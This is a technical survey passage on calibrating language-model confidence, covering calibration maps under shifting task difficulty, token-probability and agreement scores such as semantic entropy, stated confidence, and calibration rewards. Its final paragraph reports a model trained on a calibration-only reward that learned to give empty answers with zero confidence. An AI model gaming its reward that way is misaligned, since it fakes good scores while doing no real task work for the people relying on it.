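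The derivation also shows that a single map is good enough when accuracy at each score is the same across tasks, since information about the task then adds nothing. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) compared isotonic regression with a correction that also used unlabeled questions from the target task. When the fitting and test questions came from one domain, such as grade-school mathematics, the two methods differed by less than 0.0004 in average loss. When the subject or task changed, the correction using target-task questions did better on average than every map fitted to the raw scores alone.

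### A rule that accepts answers above 0.6

Suppose a company shows customers any answer with a corrected score above 0.6 and sends the rest to a person. It fitted the correction on equal numbers of easy and hard questions, so every answer gets 0.675 and is shown. The company expects about 32.5% of the answers to be wrong, which is correct for that mix of questions, but 60% of the answers to hard questions are wrong.

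If the mix then shifts so that 90% of the questions are hard, true accuracy falls to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.455. The map still returns 0.675, which is now 22 percentage points too high even as an average over all questions. The table compares four ways of setting the score for 1,000 questions, 900 of them hard.

| Scores | Easy | Hard | Answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Correct answers sent to a person |
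|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1,000 | 545 | 0 |
| Map fitted on equal numbers | 0.675 | 0.675 | 1,000 | 545 | 0 |
| Map refitted on the new mixture | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0 | 0 | 455 |
| One map for each band | 0.95 | 0.40 | 100 | 5 | 360 |

Refitting on the new mixture restores calibration on average but makes the system useless, because all 1,000 questions go to a person, including the 100 easy ones that the model almost always gets right. Only the separate maps for each difficulty band pick out the answers worth showing, and using them requires knowing a question's band before anyone has marked the answer.

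### What a temperature can't do

Temperature scaling can't even reach the correct average of 0.455. The logit of 0.8 is positive, and dividing it by any positive T leaves it positive, so σ(logit(0.8)/T) approaches 0.5 as T grows but always stays above it. Likewise, temperature scaling can't raise a score from below 0.5 to above it. Platt scaling reaches 0.455 with a = 1 and b = −1.57.

Shen showed that if every raw score is above 0.5 and accuracy is below 0.5, the expected calibration error (ECE) after temperature scaling must exceed 0.5 minus the accuracy. In 8 of 22 combinations of model and test, the search for the best temperature reached the maximum allowed value of 100, and the remaining ECE was within about 0.03 of this lower limit. Gemma 3 1B answered only 26% of the science questions correctly, but its stated confidence was near the top of the scale. Temperature scaling cut its ECE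 from 0.69 to 0.26, and Platt scaling cut it to 0.03.

The floor of 0.5 applies to a score with two outcomes, correct or incorrect. But many researchers apply the temperature to the model's probabilities for all the options of a multiple-choice question. Guo and colleagues note that with K options, the top probability then approaches 1/K as T grows, or 0.25 on four-option questions.

A strictly increasing map keeps the order of the scores and therefore their AUROC, so it can't improve how well they separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Shen proves that any set of answers that a threshold selects after such a correction can also be selected by a threshold on the raw scores. Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing, and Platt scaling is strictly increasing when its slope is positive, as it was in all 22 of Shen's combinations.

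Isotonic regression is an exception because it can give different raw scores the same corrected value. In Shen's data, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases it left only one. Such ties can change the AUROC slightly and leave fewer thresholds to choose from.

Questions with more than two options are another exception. Kumaran and colleagues describe AUROC as unaffected by temperature scaling in their study of four-option questions, but this is exactly true only for two options. Suppose the model gives one question's options probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another's 0.6, 0.4 and almost zero for the other two. At T = 2, the first question's top probability falls from 0.70 to 0.47 and the second's from 0.60 to 0.55, so their order reverses.

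### Three causes, and what refitting can repair

A single calibration map can fail on mixed tasks because the mix of tasks has changed since the map was fitted, because the same confidence score corresponds to different accuracy at different difficulties, or because the score doesn't predict correctness on hard tasks. These causes often occur together, but each needs a different fix.

When only the mixture changes, the accuracies A_d(s) stay the same and the weights P(d | s) change. In the example, this lowered the true accuracy from 0.675 to 0.455. Refitting the map on marked answers from the new mixture corrects the pooled error. New marks are not always needed, since 0.455 can be calculated directly from the accuracy in each band and the new proportions. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a 2026 audit of models that grade other models' answers, this kind of reweighting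 requires that the chance of being correct on a given kind of task has not changed and that the old data include every kind of task in the new mixture.

*SCOPE* (2026) sets a confidence threshold for models that judge which of two answers is better, aiming to keep errors among the accepted judgements at or below 10%. A threshold set on an easier benchmark let through up to 20% errors on harder ones. A threshold set on a harder benchmark gave error rates of 3.5% to 6.7% on easier ones, so the system withheld judgements it could have given while staying within the 10% limit. Thresholds carried over well between benchmarks of similar difficulty. However, the benchmarks also differ in content, so a different mix of easy and hard tasks may not fully explain the results.

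If a score means different things at different difficulties, A_d(s) varies from band to band, as in the invented example. Refitting one map on the mixture can't fix this, however many marked answers are available, but fitting a separate map for each band can if the band is known when the model answers. Multicalibration extends this idea to overlapping groups.

Such maps can differ widely between tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B, Shen's best temperature was 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on the misconceptions. The first would turn a raw score of 0.8 into 0.81, and the second into 0.54. Researchers still sometimes use one temperature across tasks. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, fitted a temperature of 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B on two-option questions about the latitudes of cities and used it for the rest of their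 experiments.

Adjusting for the task is not enough if the correction ignores the model. Across the 14 combinations of model and test where a temperature could work at all, Shen found a mean ECE of 0.157 with a single temperature, 0.155 with one per test, and 0.072 with one per combination. This is consistent with difficulty depending on the model as well as the question. Shen did not report results for one temperature per model across both tests, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from knowing the model alone.

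Results in mathematics are further evidence that scores change their meaning. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a method that learns how a model's token probabilities (its probabilities for successive pieces of text) relate to agreement among its repeated answers. The learned relation performed worse than the raw token probabilities when transferred between GSM8K and PolyMath, a multilingual set of mathematics problems. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that fitted maps from token probabilities to confidence transfer better in one direction than in the other, both between data sets and between models.

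A score is hardest to repair when it carries no information about correctness on hard tasks. Correct and incorrect answers then get the same range of scores, as can happen when a model repeats the same wrong answer on every attempt. The accuracy A_hard(s) is the same at every s, so the best map for the hard band returns that accuracy for every answer. In the example, all the hard answers get 0.40. This is perfectly calibrated within the band, but a threshold must accept either all of the answers or none, although two in five are correct. Refitting the map cannot separate the correct answers from the incorrect ones, so a different score is needed.

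In Shen's experiments, fitting a separate temperature for each test largely fixed one model's threshold but made little difference for another. He set a threshold for each of five models on the science questions so that at most 20% of accepted answers would be wrong, then applied it to the misconception questions. All five models exceeded the limit. Gemma 3 12B exceeded it by 12.6 points while answering nearly every question. With separate temperatures, it answered 35% of the questions and exceeded the limit by only 0.9 points. Llama 3.1 8B exceeded the limit by about 30 points with or without separate temperatures, so roughly half of its accepted answers were wrong. Its AUROC on those questions was 0.52, barely better than chance.

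A score can also be weak on easy tasks. Gemma 3 12B got 89% of the science questions right, but its score had an AUROC of only 0.51. The weak score did little harm there, because accepting every answer would have kept errors below 20%.

### Where a single temperature works well

The best evidence for one simple correction comes from Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three short-answer question sets. TriviaQA and Natural Questions require the model to recall facts, while SQuAD supplies a passage that contains the answer. Each model answered each question ten times. The researchers then grouped the answers by meaning and calculated confidence from the groups.

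Each correction adjusted the token probabilities before the model produced its answers. One correction was a single temperature. Another was a form of Platt scaling with two parameters for every token in the vocabulary. The most elaborate, adaptive temperature scaling, used a small additional network to choose a separate temperature at each position. The table shows calibration error for Llama 3.1 8B, measured as ECE with equal numbers of answers in each bin. Confidence is the share of the ten answers that fall in the largest group.

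| Questions | Accuracy | Better of two fixed temperatures (0.5 and 1) | One fitted temperature | Platt scaling | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72% | 0.070 | 0.049 | 0.078 | 0.084 |
| Natural Questions | 43% | 0.158 | 0.057 | 0.168 | 0.149 |
| SQuAD | 96% | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.054 |

The single temperature was clearly best on the two harder sets. On SQuAD, where the model was already well calibrated, it made little difference to this measure and raised the Brier score to 0.067, from 0.051 and 0.056 at the two fixed temperatures. Lamb and colleagues argue that the more flexible methods use their capacity to fit common words and punctuation, which reduces the training loss but has little to do with whether the answer is right. The adaptive method often reached a training loss near zero but still generalised poorly, which supports this explanation.

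Applying a temperature at this stage changes the model's answers, so the result about AUROC doesn't apply. For Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD, the same confidence measure had an AUROC of 0.73 with the fitted temperature and at most 0.62 with either fixed temperature. This gain in AUROC is an advantage over a map that corrects finished scores.

The three question sets cover a wide range of difficulty, with accuracy between 33% and 96% across the models. But the researchers fitted a separate temperature for each model on each set, using about 60,000 questions each time. For the confidence measure in the table, Llama's temperatures were 1.26 on TriviaQA, 2.00 on Natural Questions and 1.38 on SQuAD, and all three models had their highest temperature on Natural Questions, the hardest set. The study therefore shows that one temperature can beat more flexible token-level corrections within a set of short-answer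 questions. It did not test one temperature on a mixture of the sets, or report calibration separately for easier and harder questions within each set. The researchers defend fitting a correction for each task as standard practice.

*Safety-Flag* (2026) found a similar benefit in models that detect harmful content. One temperature per model reduced ECE by a factor of 3.5 to 6, for example from 0.198 to 0.035 for Mistral 7B. The researchers repeated the test on 20 random splits of the data, fitting the temperature on one half and measuring ECE on the other. Random halves contain nearly the same mixture of tasks, so according to the derivation, a single map should look good on pooled ECE.

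The adaptive method varied its temperatures by position in the text and had no measure of question difficulty, so its failure isn't evidence against corrections that depend on difficulty. It does show that extra flexibility can make a correction worse. Using a separate map for each difficulty band means fitting more parameters with fewer marked answers for each, so it will help only where accuracy at the same score differs between bands by more than the added sampling error.

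## Confidence from token probabilities and repeated answers

A calibration map rescales a raw score without adding information, so the choice of score matters at least as much as the choice of map. Two kinds of score need no training on answers marked right or wrong. Token-based scores use the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in its answer. Agreement scores measure how consistent the model's answers are when it is asked the same question several times. Both separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well on short factual questions, but on many harder tasks they do little better than chance.

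### Four scores from token probabilities

At each step of an answer, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. Write p_r for the probability of the token that appeared at position r in an answer of N tokens. The **sequence log-probability** is

ℓ = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N

and e^ℓ is the probability that the model produces exactly this text. Longer answers nearly always have lower probabilities, because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.98 each give 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36, although the model was almost certain of every one.

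The **length-normalised** score divides ℓ by N. Exponentiating it gives e^(ℓ/N), the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.98 in the example. Many papers report perplexity, which is 1 divided by this mean.

**Token entropy** uses the whole distribution at each position and not only the token that appeared:

H_r = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v), summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary

Token entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. Researchers usually average it over the tokens in an answer. Zhao and colleagues applied the score 1/(1 + H), where H is this average, to mathematics problems.

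Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced **P(True)** in 2022. After the model answers a question, it receives the question and its own answer and judges whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability it assigns to "true" as the next token. Of the four scores, only P(True) is meant as the probability that the answer is correct. Ou and colleagues object that it adds the uncertainty of the judgement to the uncertainty of the answer.

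All four scores require token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has them, but *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) notes that many commercial models don't return them. Token entropy needs the most data, because it uses the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have written.

### How wording and reasoning distort them

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) illustrates the main weakness of these scores with two answers, "The capital of France is Paris" and "It's Paris", which state the same fact but get different scores. A model that is certain of a fact can look uncertain because it divides its probability among many wordings.

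Length normalisation can hide low confidence in the key word of an answer. Suppose a model writes "The capital of France is Madrid." with a probability of 0.05 for "Madrid" and 0.99 for each of the other six tokens, counting the full stop. The geometric mean is 0.65. If the model had written only "Madrid", with the same probability, the score would have been 0.05. Using the lowest token probability in the answer avoids this problem, but in a long answer the lowest value may come from an unusual word choice unrelated to the fact.

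Hoche and colleagues gave more weight to the tokens that carry the answer, which they identified with a separately trained model. This raised the average AUROC of token entropy from 0.640 to 0.678 across 18 combinations of model and data set. But on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the AUROC fell from 0.738 to 0.699.

Reasoning text makes these problems worse because a worked solution can run to hundreds of tokens. Ou and colleagues report that Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, solved about 70% of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K when it wrote out its reasoning. The sequence probability had an ECE of 0.69, which is what scores close to zero on every problem would produce. The length-normalised score had an ECE of only 0.05, but its AUROC was 0.64.

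Scoring only the final answer doesn't solve the problem, because the probability of that answer mostly measures whether the model copied its own result correctly. Once a model has written that the total comes to 42, it will almost certainly repeat 42 as its answer, whether or not the earlier steps were right.

### From repeated answers to semantic entropy

Agreement scores avoid some of these problems by comparing what the answers mean. The simplest is **self-consistency**. The model answers the same question, say, ten times, and the confidence in an answer is the share of the ten that agree with it. This requires only the text of the answers, but it takes ten times as much computation as a single answer. Comparing answers is easy when they are numbers or option letters, but harder when they are sentences.

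**Semantic entropy**, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed in 2023, is designed for free text. It has four steps.

1. Sample several answers, often ten or twenty, with enough randomness for them to vary.
2. Compare the answers in pairs, using an entailment model, which is a smaller model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two answers go into the same group only if each follows from the other. "It opened in 1889" follows from "It opened in May 1889", but not the other way round, so these two would go into different groups.
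3. Give each group k a probability P_k. The simplest choice is the share of the answers that fall into it.
4. Calculate the entropy of the groups, H = −Σₖ Pₖ ln Pₖ.

Suppose a model names the capital of Australia ten times and answers Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once. Then

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.80

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. With ten answers, it ranges from 0, when they all agree, to ln 10 ≈ 2.30, when they all differ.

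Self-consistency gives Canberra a confidence of 0.7, Sydney 0.2 and Melbourne 0.1. Semantic entropy measures uncertainty across all the sampled answers, so "Sydney" gets the same score of 0.80 as "Canberra". This score is not a probability, and converting it to one requires fitting a function from entropy to accuracy on graded answers, as Hoche and colleagues did.

Another version of step 3 weights each answer by its sequence probability. Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, give the formula. Answer i gets the weight

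e^(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(ℓⱼ)

and P_k is the sum of the weights in group k. This version needs token probabilities, and it brings back the dependence on wording. Suppose the seven Canberra answers are seven different sentences with a probability of 0.05 each, while "Sydney" has a probability of 0.20 and "Melbourne" 0.10. The groups then have total weights of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.10 before normalisation. Sydney becomes the most probable group, with a share of 0.47, and the entropy rises to 0.97 nats.

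Agreement also depends on how random the sampling is. If the model always picks its most probable token, all ten answers are identical and the entropy is zero on every question. Entropies are therefore comparable only if they come from the same sampling settings and number of answers.

### Unanimous answers, right and wrong

If all ten answers are "Canberra", they form one group with P = 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. The entropy is the same if all ten are "Sydney". Weighting by sequence probability doesn't change this, because the one group still has all the weight. Self-consistency is also 1 in both cases, so no calibration map of these scores can separate them.

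Unanimous answers are still useful evidence when most of them are right, as they tend to be on easy questions. But in the worst case, a model repeats its mistakes more consistently than its correct answers. It might give the same popular misconception ten times out of ten, but reach the right answer to a difficult problem only seven times out of ten. Confidence based on agreement would then rank wrong answers above right ones, and its AUROC would be below 0.5. The best calibration map would slope downwards for those questions and upwards for easy ones, so no single map could serve both.

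Graph-based variants replace the all-or-nothing grouping with degrees of similarity. Zhen Lin, Shubhendu Trivedi and Jimeng Sun proposed several in 2024. Each answer is a point, and the line between any two points has a weight from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the answers match. The measure Deg is one minus the average weight, including each answer's perfect match with itself. EigV is calculated from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the weights, and acts as a count of groups that can be fractional.

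In the Canberra example, with weights of 1 within groups and 0 between them, the average weight is (49 + 4 + 1)/100 = 0.54. Deg is therefore 0.46, and EigV is 3. Partial matches would give values in between, which helps when the entailment model is unsure. But ten identical answers always give a Deg of 0 and an EigV of 1, whether they are right or wrong.

### Semantic entropy on 700 hard questions

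Hayes and colleagues tested how well agreement scores work on hard questions. Their main aim was to promote Pinocchio, a correctness predictor they trained on marked answers, and agreement scores were among the methods they compared it with. For commercial models, they first tried a cheaper approach, sampling five answers from a small open-weight model instead of the model that had given the answer. This failed, with an AUROC of 0.467 for semantic entropy, so they repeated the test with samples from the answering model.

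The researchers sampled ten answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 700 questions, 100 from each of seven benchmarks, and used the published code for each method. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.476 over all the questions. The same procedure gave 0.740 on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, 0.679 on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ and 0.629 on another set of short questions, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the low overall AUROC. It stayed low with more samples, at 0.486 with 20 answers per question and 0.477 with 40.

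The table shows the results for each benchmark. The graph-based column gives the best of three measures, and SPUQ rewords the question between samples.

| Benchmark | Right answers out of 100 | Semantic entropy | Best graph-based measure | SPUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mathematics, code, reasoning) | 53 | 0.404 | 0.682 | 0.422 |
| ChemBench (chemistry) | 43 | 0.493 | 0.468 | 0.568 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.556 |
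| Humanity's Last Exam | 14 | 0.532 | 0.503 | 0.549 |
| OmniMath (olympiad mathematics) | 6 | 0.582 | 0.709 | 0.876 |
| BBEH (reasoning puzzles) | 3 | 0.352 | 0.644 | 0.478 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 2 | 0.441 | 0.495 | 0.827 |
| All 700 questions | 150 of 700 | 0.476 | 0.553 | 0.482 |

The overall AUROC comes from 150 right and 550 wrong answers, so its sampling error is about 0.05 in either direction, far too little to explain the gap between it and the AUROC on TriviaQA.

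Several rows are almost uninformative because they contain so few right answers. On SimpleQA, only two answers were right, so moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the AUROC by 0.5. The high values for SPUQ on OmniMath and SimpleQA are based on six and two right answers, respectively. Many of the differences that Hayes and colleagues interpret are also based on very few right answers, including the lowest value for semantic entropy, which is based on three.

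Semantic entropy gave similar results for other models. Its AUROC was 0.479 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 0.489 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got 25.3% of its questions right. On almost 1,600 questions each, it was 0.514 for Mistral's Devstral-2-24B and 0.558 for IBM's Granite-4.1-30B. Hayes and colleagues call all of these values near random. With that many questions, though, Granite's 0.558 is probably a weak but real signal, and SPUQ reached 0.588 on the same model.

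Token probabilities did no better on the 700 questions. Llama's AUROC was 0.521 for the sequence log-probability, 0.447 for the lowest token log-probability and 0.413 for the length-normalised score. The last figure means that the wording of wrong answers was, if anything, more predictable than that of right ones. The paper also lists 0.520 for token entropy and 0.610 for stated confidence, but both numbers are identical to results it reports for other models, so they may not be measurements of Llama.

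The paper also presents a rival method, Pinocchio, which is a reason for caution. The seven benchmarks come from those used to train Pinocchio, which had an AUROC of 0.811 on the same answers. That could inflate Pinocchio's score, but it wouldn't lower semantic entropy's score to chance. The choice of benchmarks matters more for how far the result generalises, because even strong models make many mistakes on these tests.

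### Repeated mistakes or poor grouping

Hayes and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the model follows the same wrong reasoning in every sample, so further sampling can't reveal the mistake. The other is that the entailment model, which was trained on pairs of short sentences, can't group answers several paragraphs long. It fails to group correct answers that are worded differently or to separate wrong answers that look alike.

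Better grouping would fix the second problem but not the first. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, although researchers could do so by extracting the final answers and comparing them directly.

On LiveBench, which has the most even split of right and wrong answers, one of the graph-based measures reached 0.682, while semantic entropy reached 0.404. Both used ten answers per question. If the model had simply repeated its mistakes, the graph-based measure should have failed too. Its success suggests that the answers held useful information that semantic entropy lost by grouping them. Picking the best of three measures after seeing the results somewhat exaggerates the difference.

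Ou and colleagues compared 16 methods on three data sets with four small models, Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion. When models answer without reasoning, Deg and EigV rank best on an average of seven measures across the data sets and models, with sequence probability next. The AUROC figures for each data set, averaged here over the four models, look much more like the results of Hayes and colleagues than this ranking does.

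| Score | TriviaQA | GSM8K (word problems) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Deg | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Deg is the best of these methods on trivia and at least as good as the others elsewhere, but none is very good outside trivia. The P(True) figure for GSM8K is not strictly comparable with the others because the two Qwen3 models appear to have answered correctly far more often in that test.

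The ranking also leaves out DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest model in the study. Deg's AUROC for that model was 0.57 on TriviaQA, 0.68 on GSM8K and 0.41 on HumanEval. DeepSeek-V3 got about three quarters of the trivia questions right, so the low AUROC there isn't due to the model failing on hard questions. One possible reason is that a strong model's remaining mistakes are mostly ones it repeats each time it is asked.

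Agreement scores can still be useful when a model has a high failure rate. Qwen3-1.7B got only about a fifth of the trivia questions right, roughly the same share as Llama on the 700 hard questions, yet semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.70. A model that hasn't learned a name or date tends to guess differently each time, so disagreement among its answers suggests that it is guessing. Agreement can therefore be more informative on one set of questions than on another with the same failure rate, so correcting for difficulty alone may not be enough.

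Semantic entropy and Deg can still work on long answers. When Qwen3-1.7B answered GSM8K questions without reasoning, it got only 2% or 3% right, and both methods had an AUROC of 0.46. Writing out its reasoning made the same questions much easier for the model. It solved about 70% of them, and the AUROC rose to 0.74 for semantic entropy and 0.88 for Deg. On HumanEval, however, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.50 even with reasoning. The model solved almost 60% of those tasks, so the failure rate can't explain the result. Poor grouping of the answers may explain it, because an entailment model trained on ordinary sentences is bad at judging whether two programs do the same thing.

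Raw agreement scores are also badly calibrated in ways that change with the task. Ou and colleagues report that the agreement score Deg had an ECE of 0.83 on GSM8K when Qwen3-1.7B answered without reasoning, and 0.04 when it reasoned first. A model that repeats the same wrong answer gets a confidence score close to 1 on problems it almost never solves.

### Better grouping

Raveendran and colleagues explain that semantic entropy is too low when different answers are grouped together and too high when answers with the same meaning are split. Suppose all ten answers say that the capital is Paris, six in one word and four in a full sentence. If the entailment model treats the two forms as different answers, the entropy is 0.67 nats instead of 0. That is close to the 0.80 nats in the Canberra example, where the model gave three different answers.

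Hoche and colleagues gave an entailment model 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." The model rated their similarity at only 0.29 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A general-purpose sentence-similarity model made the opposite mistake. When the researchers changed only the key fact in an answer, it rated the contradictory pair at 0.91 on average, because almost all the words were the same.

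They then trained a model to compare answers to the same question. The training data came from repeated answers by Llama 3.1 8B, which another model had marked as right or wrong. Two right answers must mean the same thing, and a right and a wrong answer must differ, so the marks show which answers belong together. The trained model learned to place matching answers close together and others further apart. It processes each answer once instead of once for every pair, which cut the time for comparing 20 answers from about 1.2 seconds to 0.03.

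This comparison step raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726 over the 18 combinations of model and data set. Graph-based and related methods also improved, and the best reached 0.76. Across seven methods tested on each combination, the step helped in 120 of 126 cases.

The gains varied greatly. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.577 to 0.840, while on a set of image questions that people wrote to fool models it rose only from 0.637 to 0.666. Part of the gain on TriviaQA may come from an unusually low baseline. Hayes and colleagues had measured 0.740 with ordinary entailment, and Ou and colleagues between 0.70 and 0.81, though with other models. All six data sets consist of short questions about facts or images, so the gains from better grouping may differ for long mathematical reasoning or code.

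Raveendran and colleagues group answers by clustering instead of using an entailment model. They turn each answer, together with its question, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group answers whose lists are close together. They use one actual answer to represent each group, so a person can check whether the grouping makes sense. The method performed about as well as ordinary semantic entropy on short questions. However, for each model and data set, they separately tuned the settings that control how tight a group must be, using answers marked right or wrong. The method may need to be tuned again for a new kind of task.

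Better grouping can recover information that the samples contain, but even perfect grouping cannot reveal a mistake if the language model gives the same wrong answer every time. Hoche and colleagues point out that their trained model correctly puts identical wrong answers into one group. It measures whether answers agree and cannot check whether they are true.

### Confident misconceptions

Common misconceptions are a natural test of this limit, because a model that has learned one from its training text may repeat it with high confidence. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, tested how well several scores could tell right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA's 817 misconception questions. The answers were supplied by the benchmark rather than generated by the models.

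| Model | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

All the AUROC values are close to chance except, perhaps, P(True) for Qwen2 7B, which the paper reports as 0.64 in one place and 0.48 in another. Cho and colleagues conclude that these scores reflect what the model believes, not whether the belief is correct. A model can be entirely certain of a popular myth, in which case a measure of its uncertainty will not detect the error.

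The conclusion is plausible, but the semantic entropy column is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Semantic entropy is normally computed for a question, not for an individual answer. If it was computed from fresh samples for each question, the right and wrong answers would get the same value, so the AUROC would be close to 0.5 even on questions without any misconceptions. A fairer test would grade the models' own answers and check whether the wrong ones had higher entropy.

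P(True) doesn't have this problem, because it depends on the answer that the model is judging. For Qwen2 7B, it had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.95 on three ordinary sets covering science questions, common sense and fact-checking, but it was close to useless on misconceptions. Testing only on the ordinary sets would not have revealed this failure.

The models in this test are small and old, and newer ones may have fewer misconceptions. The remaining misconceptions would still be hard to detect by sampling, because low semantic entropy shows only that the model keeps giving the same answer. High semantic entropy may show that a question is hard for the model.

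## Confidence the model states, and how it is trained

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number is more direct than inferring it from token probabilities or agreement among its answers. This adds only a few words to the reply and works even with commercial models that don't return token probabilities. Without special training, the numbers are mostly high and change little with question difficulty. Training with a suitable reward improves them a great deal on average, but much of the hard-easy effect remains.

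### Ways of asking

Xu and colleagues compared several prompts on their high-school, college and expert science questions. The simplest prompt asks for an answer and a confidence in the same reply. Another asks for the model's best few guesses, with a probability for each. A quiz prompt asks the model to answer ten questions and estimate how many it got right.

Answer-free confidence estimation, the researchers' own method, also uses ten questions but has the model estimate how many it can answer correctly in one prompt and answer them in another. The table gives ECE averaged over physics, chemistry and biology.

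| Model | Level | Confidence with the answer | Several guesses | Quiz | Answer-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | High school | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | Expert | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 70B | High school | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3 70B | Expert | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | High school | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Expert | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

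The answer-free method had the lowest error on expert questions for all three models. It differs from the quiz mainly in that the model judges the questions without answering them first, which cut the error for Claude 3 Sonnet from 0.50 to 0.16. Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer dominates the reply, so the model falls back on its usual level of confidence.

Part of the improvement came from lower confidence on all questions, including easy ones. Llama 3 70B got 90% of the college biology questions right with either method, but its ECE rose from 0.01 to 0.17 when it gave its confidence without answering. A model with 90% accuracy can't be overconfident by more than 10 points, so at least some of this error was underconfidence. Only GPT-4o's confidence became clearly more sensitive to difficulty. The other two models' confidence stayed fairly flat across tasks where their accuracy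 differed widely.

The answer-free method also gives one number for each set of ten questions, so it can't rank the answers within a set. A version for single questions would still estimate the model's chance of answering the question correctly, not the chance that a particular answer is right.

Stated confidence also changes with cues unrelated to accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that the models stated higher confidence when told to answer as an expert than when told to answer as a layman, although their accuracy was similar.

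### A few high numbers

Models tend to use only a small part of the confidence scale. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected ten answers to each of about 37,000 mathematics questions from three open-weight models. Stated confidence clustered on the same few high values whether the answer was right or wrong. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, though one of the models, Qwen3-8B, got 39% of a held-out sample of these questions wrong.

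This clustering leaves few usable thresholds, because no calibration map can separate answers that share a score. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that one trained model gave half of its answers on programming tasks the highest confidence value it used.

### A reward for honest confidence

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each training question several times, a program gives every attempt a numerical reward, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. The usual reward is R = Z, where Z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0 whether the model gives it a confidence of 0.05 or 0.99, so this reward does not train the model to state its confidence accurately.

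Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence C:

R = Z − (C − Z)²

A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence earns −0.81. Suppose an answer is correct with probability p and the model states a confidence of c. The first section showed that the expected squared error is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

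E[R] = p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)²

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, the probability that the answer is correct. Its value is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. When c = p, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09. Stating a confidence of 0.9 for the first answer would reduce its expected reward to 0.27.

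Without the correctness term Z, the reward would favor an answer that is certain to be wrong over the answer with a 60% chance of being correct. If the stated confidence equals the true chance p of being correct, the expected reward would be −p(1 − p), which is 0 for the wrong answer and −0.24 for the other. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the calibration term alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which produced a perfect ECE and Brier score but zero accuracy.

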